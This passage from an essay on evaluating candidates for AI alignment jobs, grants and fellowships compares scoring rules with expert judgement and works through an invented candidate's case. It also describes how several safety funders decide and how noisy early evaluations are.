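Any two useful signals will agree a little because both partly reflect how good the person is. If that were the only reason, these two would correlate at about 0.1 (0.33 × 0.30). A correlation of 0.7 means they also share most of their errors.

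A lab's name and a letter from the same lab could easily overlap a lot as evidence, since both may reflect one person's opinion. The letter adds more if it describes what the candidate did after joining. A letter from someone at another organisation who used the candidate's code would probably overlap less.

A weaker signal can be the better one to add if it overlaps less with the first. A signal with a validity of only 0.15 that correlates at 0.1 with the first would raise R to 0.35, slightly higher than the signal with a validity of 0.30 did when it correlated at 0.7.

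### Scoring rules and overall impressions

The formula assumes that the assessor weights the evidence well, which people find hard to do in their heads. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a fixed rule, such as adding up each applicant's scores, with an expert's or a committee's overall judgement of the same information.

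| Outcome | Validity of fixed rule | Validity of overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If an employer hired ten of 100 applicants using the rule, with its validity of 0.44, the average hire would be about 0.77 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Using the experts' judgments, with a validity of 0.28, the difference would be about 0.49. The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and often had more information than the rule used.

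The main problem seems to be that experts weigh evidence inconsistently. An expert may give a lot of weight to publications for one applicant and to the interview for the next. If researchers estimate the expert's average weights and apply them to every applicant, the resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that found little or no offsetting benefit from insights that experts might have and a formula would miss.

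The samples were mostly small, and some formulas had an advantage because researchers tested them on the same people they had fitted them to. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse. None of the studies covered alignment researchers. The closest was perhaps one on graduate admissions, in which a formula had a validity of 0.40 and the committee's ratings had 0.19, but the committee's 0.19 came from only 23 students.

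Few alignment organisations have enough data to estimate how much weight each piece of evidence should get, but equal weights often work almost as well, according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020). The tutorial recommends deciding what to predict, choosing evidence known to be relevant, scoring each piece separately on a common scale and only then adding up the scores. In its example with five candidates, doubling two of the four weights swapped the third and fourth places but didn't change who came first.

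Adding every available score would be a mistake, though. Suppose an employer has a test with a validity of 0.33 and gives equal weight to a second score that has a validity of 0.10 and correlates with the test at 0.7. The total then has a validity of only 0.23. Adding a score for a lab's name could lower validity in the same way if the score for past papers already reflects the name. Missing evidence also needs care, because a rule that gives zero points for having no solo work will penalise people whose employers don't let them publish.

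Committees often dislike rules because they want to use their own judgement. Meijer and colleagues suggest scoring the overall impression and adding it as one more item, which does little harm if its weight is small. Letting people change the total afterwards is riskier, since this can bring back the inconsistency that the rule removed.

### One candidate, three assessors

Noor, an invented candidate, is a middle author on three papers from one frontier lab, each with about 25 authors. According to a contribution statement, she and five others "built and ran the evaluations". Her team lead has written her a glowing letter, and she has no solo work.

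In the earlier example of a selective lab, 20 of the 56 people hired were strong researchers. Suppose 60% of the strong ones and 40% of the others could get a letter as good as Noor's. The letter raises her chance of being strong to 45%, and her lack of solo work lowers it to about 41%. Her three papers barely matter, because under the equal-weights model they remove less than half a percent of the uncertainty about her. The contribution statement mainly helps an assessor decide what to ask.

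So her chance of being strong is about 40%. The next table shows how further evidence might change it, using invented success rates.

| Next evidence | Strong people who do well | Others who do well | Chance she is strong if she does well | If she does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter from her lab | 80% | 65% | 45% | 28% |
| Call to a colleague she didn't name | 70% | 35% | 57% | 24% |
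| Four-hour task, graded anonymously | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| Three months of paid work | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |

Evidence is worth gathering only if some possible result would change the decision. An assessor who would reject Noor at both 40% and 45% has no use for the second letter, however easy it is to get.

The hiring manager wants someone to design evaluations. If a bad hire would harm the team three times as much as a good one would help it, the manager should hire only someone with at least a 75% chance of being strong. No single result in the table is enough for Noor to reach that threshold, but good results on both the task and the call would raise the chance that Noor is strong to 80%, if the errors in the two are unrelated.

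The manager should start with the task, and ask Noor's permission to call a colleague only if she does well. A call takes less effort and would normally come first, but Noor still works at the lab, and a call could reveal that she is looking to leave. The task should have her make some choices about what to measure, because managers told BlueDot that they struggle to find people who can lead work independently, and nothing in Noor's file shows whether she can.

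**The funder** has an application from Noor for $100,000 to work alone for a year. Suppose the year's work would be worth $200,000 to the funder if she is strong and nothing if she isn't. At 40%, the grant would lose $20,000 on average, so a funder who had to decide immediately should say no. It has better options:

| Plan | Average gain before the cost of assessment |
|---|---|
| Fund the full year now | −$20,000 |
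| Fund three months, then renew if the work is good | $10,000 |
| Set the task, then fund the full year if she does well | $12,000 |
| Set the task, then fund three months, then renew if the work is good | $16,000 |

The task is clearly worth a few hundred dollars and some of a grader's time. A manager at one fund guessed that the fund spends about an hour per $10,000 granted, which would allow ten hours for Noor. Her task should be to choose a problem and plan the first month without a colleague's help, since that is what the grant would pay for. For a renewal, she also needs enough notice that she isn't left without an income while the funder decides.

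**The fellowship** has hundreds of applicants and can't investigate each one in this much detail, so it would do better to give everyone still under consideration the same short task. If its application form has a validity of 0.33 and the task has the properties assumed earlier (a validity of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.2 with the form), adding the task would raise the average quality of the top tenth from about 0.58 to 0.72 standard deviations above the average applicant.

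The fellowship's selectors should also ask whether Noor needs the place. She already has experienced colleagues and a salary, so three months of mentoring might change little even if she is excellent. The case for choosing her is stronger if her lab uses her only as an engineer and she wants to learn to lead research.

### How real funders and teams decide

The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants, many to individual alignment researchers. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described its process in 2023. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the application if its average score passed a threshold. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications. Managers scored carefully only near the threshold. This was a sensible use of their time, but it makes the scores less useful for checking later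 whether they predicted results.

This process combined human judgements with a fixed rule. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same system and adds that the other managers can read the investigator's assessment before scoring. That saves them work, but it probably leads them to repeat the investigator's mistakes. Averaging three scores cuts the error variance by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only a fifth if the errors correlate at 0.7. The managers could instead score the application first, then read the assessment and record any change to their scores.

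The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) its head explains that the fund's record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, and that a new team using the name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. Assessors could apply the same reasoning to a lab whose best-known researchers have left.

Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. A funder with records of past grants' results could use them to set those weights.

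The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds, which runs it, expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. If a successful grant were worth ten times its cost, a funder with unlimited money should accept anyone with more than a 10% chance of success. Testing Noor would then be pointless, because her chance of success would still be above 10% if she failed the task. But funds have limited money, so they have to compare her with other applicants. The ARM Fund also warns that some grants do active harm, for example by speeding up AI progress, and a high potential benefit doesn't remove that risk.

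Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked applicants to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) to start with a 300-word expression of interest, even if they had barely thought about the topics. It says an investigator then talks to the applicant and to other people, asks for written material and writes up the case, going deeper for larger grants. It is right to gather more evidence when more money is at stake. However, the call's suggested projects have the same drawback as Nanda's list of problems.

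The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded a new team in London. The organisation behind the team applied before hiring its researchers, so the institute couldn't assess them individually. It could instead assess the plan and the organisation, which it had already worked with.

That team then paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal explaining a gap in current safety research, how they would approach it and how they would share the results. The team graded the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Its research lead thought the proposals and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did, and used interviews mostly to judge fit. Proposals and references probably have different weaknesses, since a referee can't write an applicant's proposal and the referee's reputation can't influence anonymous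 grading. The tests cost only about $10,000 for seven hires, but the team was four months old when it reported this, so it was too early to know whether it had chosen well.

### How noisy early evaluations are

Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that newcomers to alignment give up too easily after a rejection. A reader may spend ten minutes on an application, and even a day of interviews covers only a few hours of someone's work. Candidates can have a bad morning, or happen to have practised a similar coding problem. Organisations occasionally reject a good candidate through a clerical error. Chan himself was told in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute, and he was working on model evaluations when he wrote the piece.

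The post includes a small check by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so a typical change was nearly half that range. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

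The researcher reconstructed the original ratings from memory, which could make them look more or less accurate than they were. Some of the changes must also reflect real improvement. The personal stories in the post show that one rejection doesn't rule out a good career, but they can't show how many rejections were mistakes, because they come from people who eventually succeeded.

Beth Barnes, who managed the evaluations project where Chan worked, says she was often very uncertain even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current skill. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. An employer comparing two people after a trial should check that both got similar help.

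A rejection can also reflect the funder's budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's funding threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by the time Zhang and Parikh wrote. An application with an average score of 2.3 would have succeeded in early autumn 2022 and failed a few months later.

Assessors should give little weight to an applicant's earlier rejections. Suppose programmes accept 30% of strong applicants and 5% of others. One rejection lowers the chance that an applicant is strong from 50% to 42%. Three rejections would lower it to 29% if the programmes' mistakes were unrelated, but if all three programmes relied on the same coding score, the second and third rejections would not lower it further.

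If the same figures hold and the mistakes in each round are unrelated, a strong person who applies three times has a 66% chance of getting in at least once, compared with 14% for a weaker one. Reapplying is usually worthwhile for the applicant if the form is short. Repeat applications also let the programme correct mistakes with little extra work, although they let in more weak applicants too. A new reader should grade the new application before seeing the old score. The programme can then combine the two scores, giving the old one less weight if the person has had time to improve.

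Noise matters most near the cut-off. If two applicants' scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on a measure with a validity of 0.41, the higher scorer has only about a 53% chance of being the better performer. A programme could truthfully tell applicants who just missed out that the decision was close, which would be more useful to them than a standard rejection.

### When the evidence conflicts

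Work the assessor can examine should usually count for more than a lab's name or a place on a byline. Noor's three famous papers shouldn't make up for a poor anonymous proposal, and her place in the middle of their bylines shouldn't count against an excellent one. The exception is work on a task that doesn't resemble the job. For example, a bad score on a timed coding puzzle is weak evidence against someone being hired to choose research questions.

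A conflict between a work sample and a reference is harder to settle. If a referee watched Noor redesign a failing evaluation over four months, their detailed account should outweigh a mediocre result on a four-hour task, which can't show that kind of work. General praise shouldn't outweigh it, even from someone famous. The task should count for more for a solo grant than for a team job, because Noor's success at the lab may be partly due to her colleagues.

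If Noor claims she designed the evaluation but the contribution statement credits someone else, the assessor should ask a third person who was there, because neither account is reliable enough to settle the question. Good performance on a task outweighs a lack of solo work or a missing paper.

If the committee prefers a candidate who scored lower than another, it should normally follow the scores unless somebody can name a relevant fact that the scores left out. For example, proof that a candidate fabricated results should end the application whatever the total. A feeling that the candidate "isn't quite a researcher" doesn't justify overriding the scores, and the committee should have scored it with everything else.
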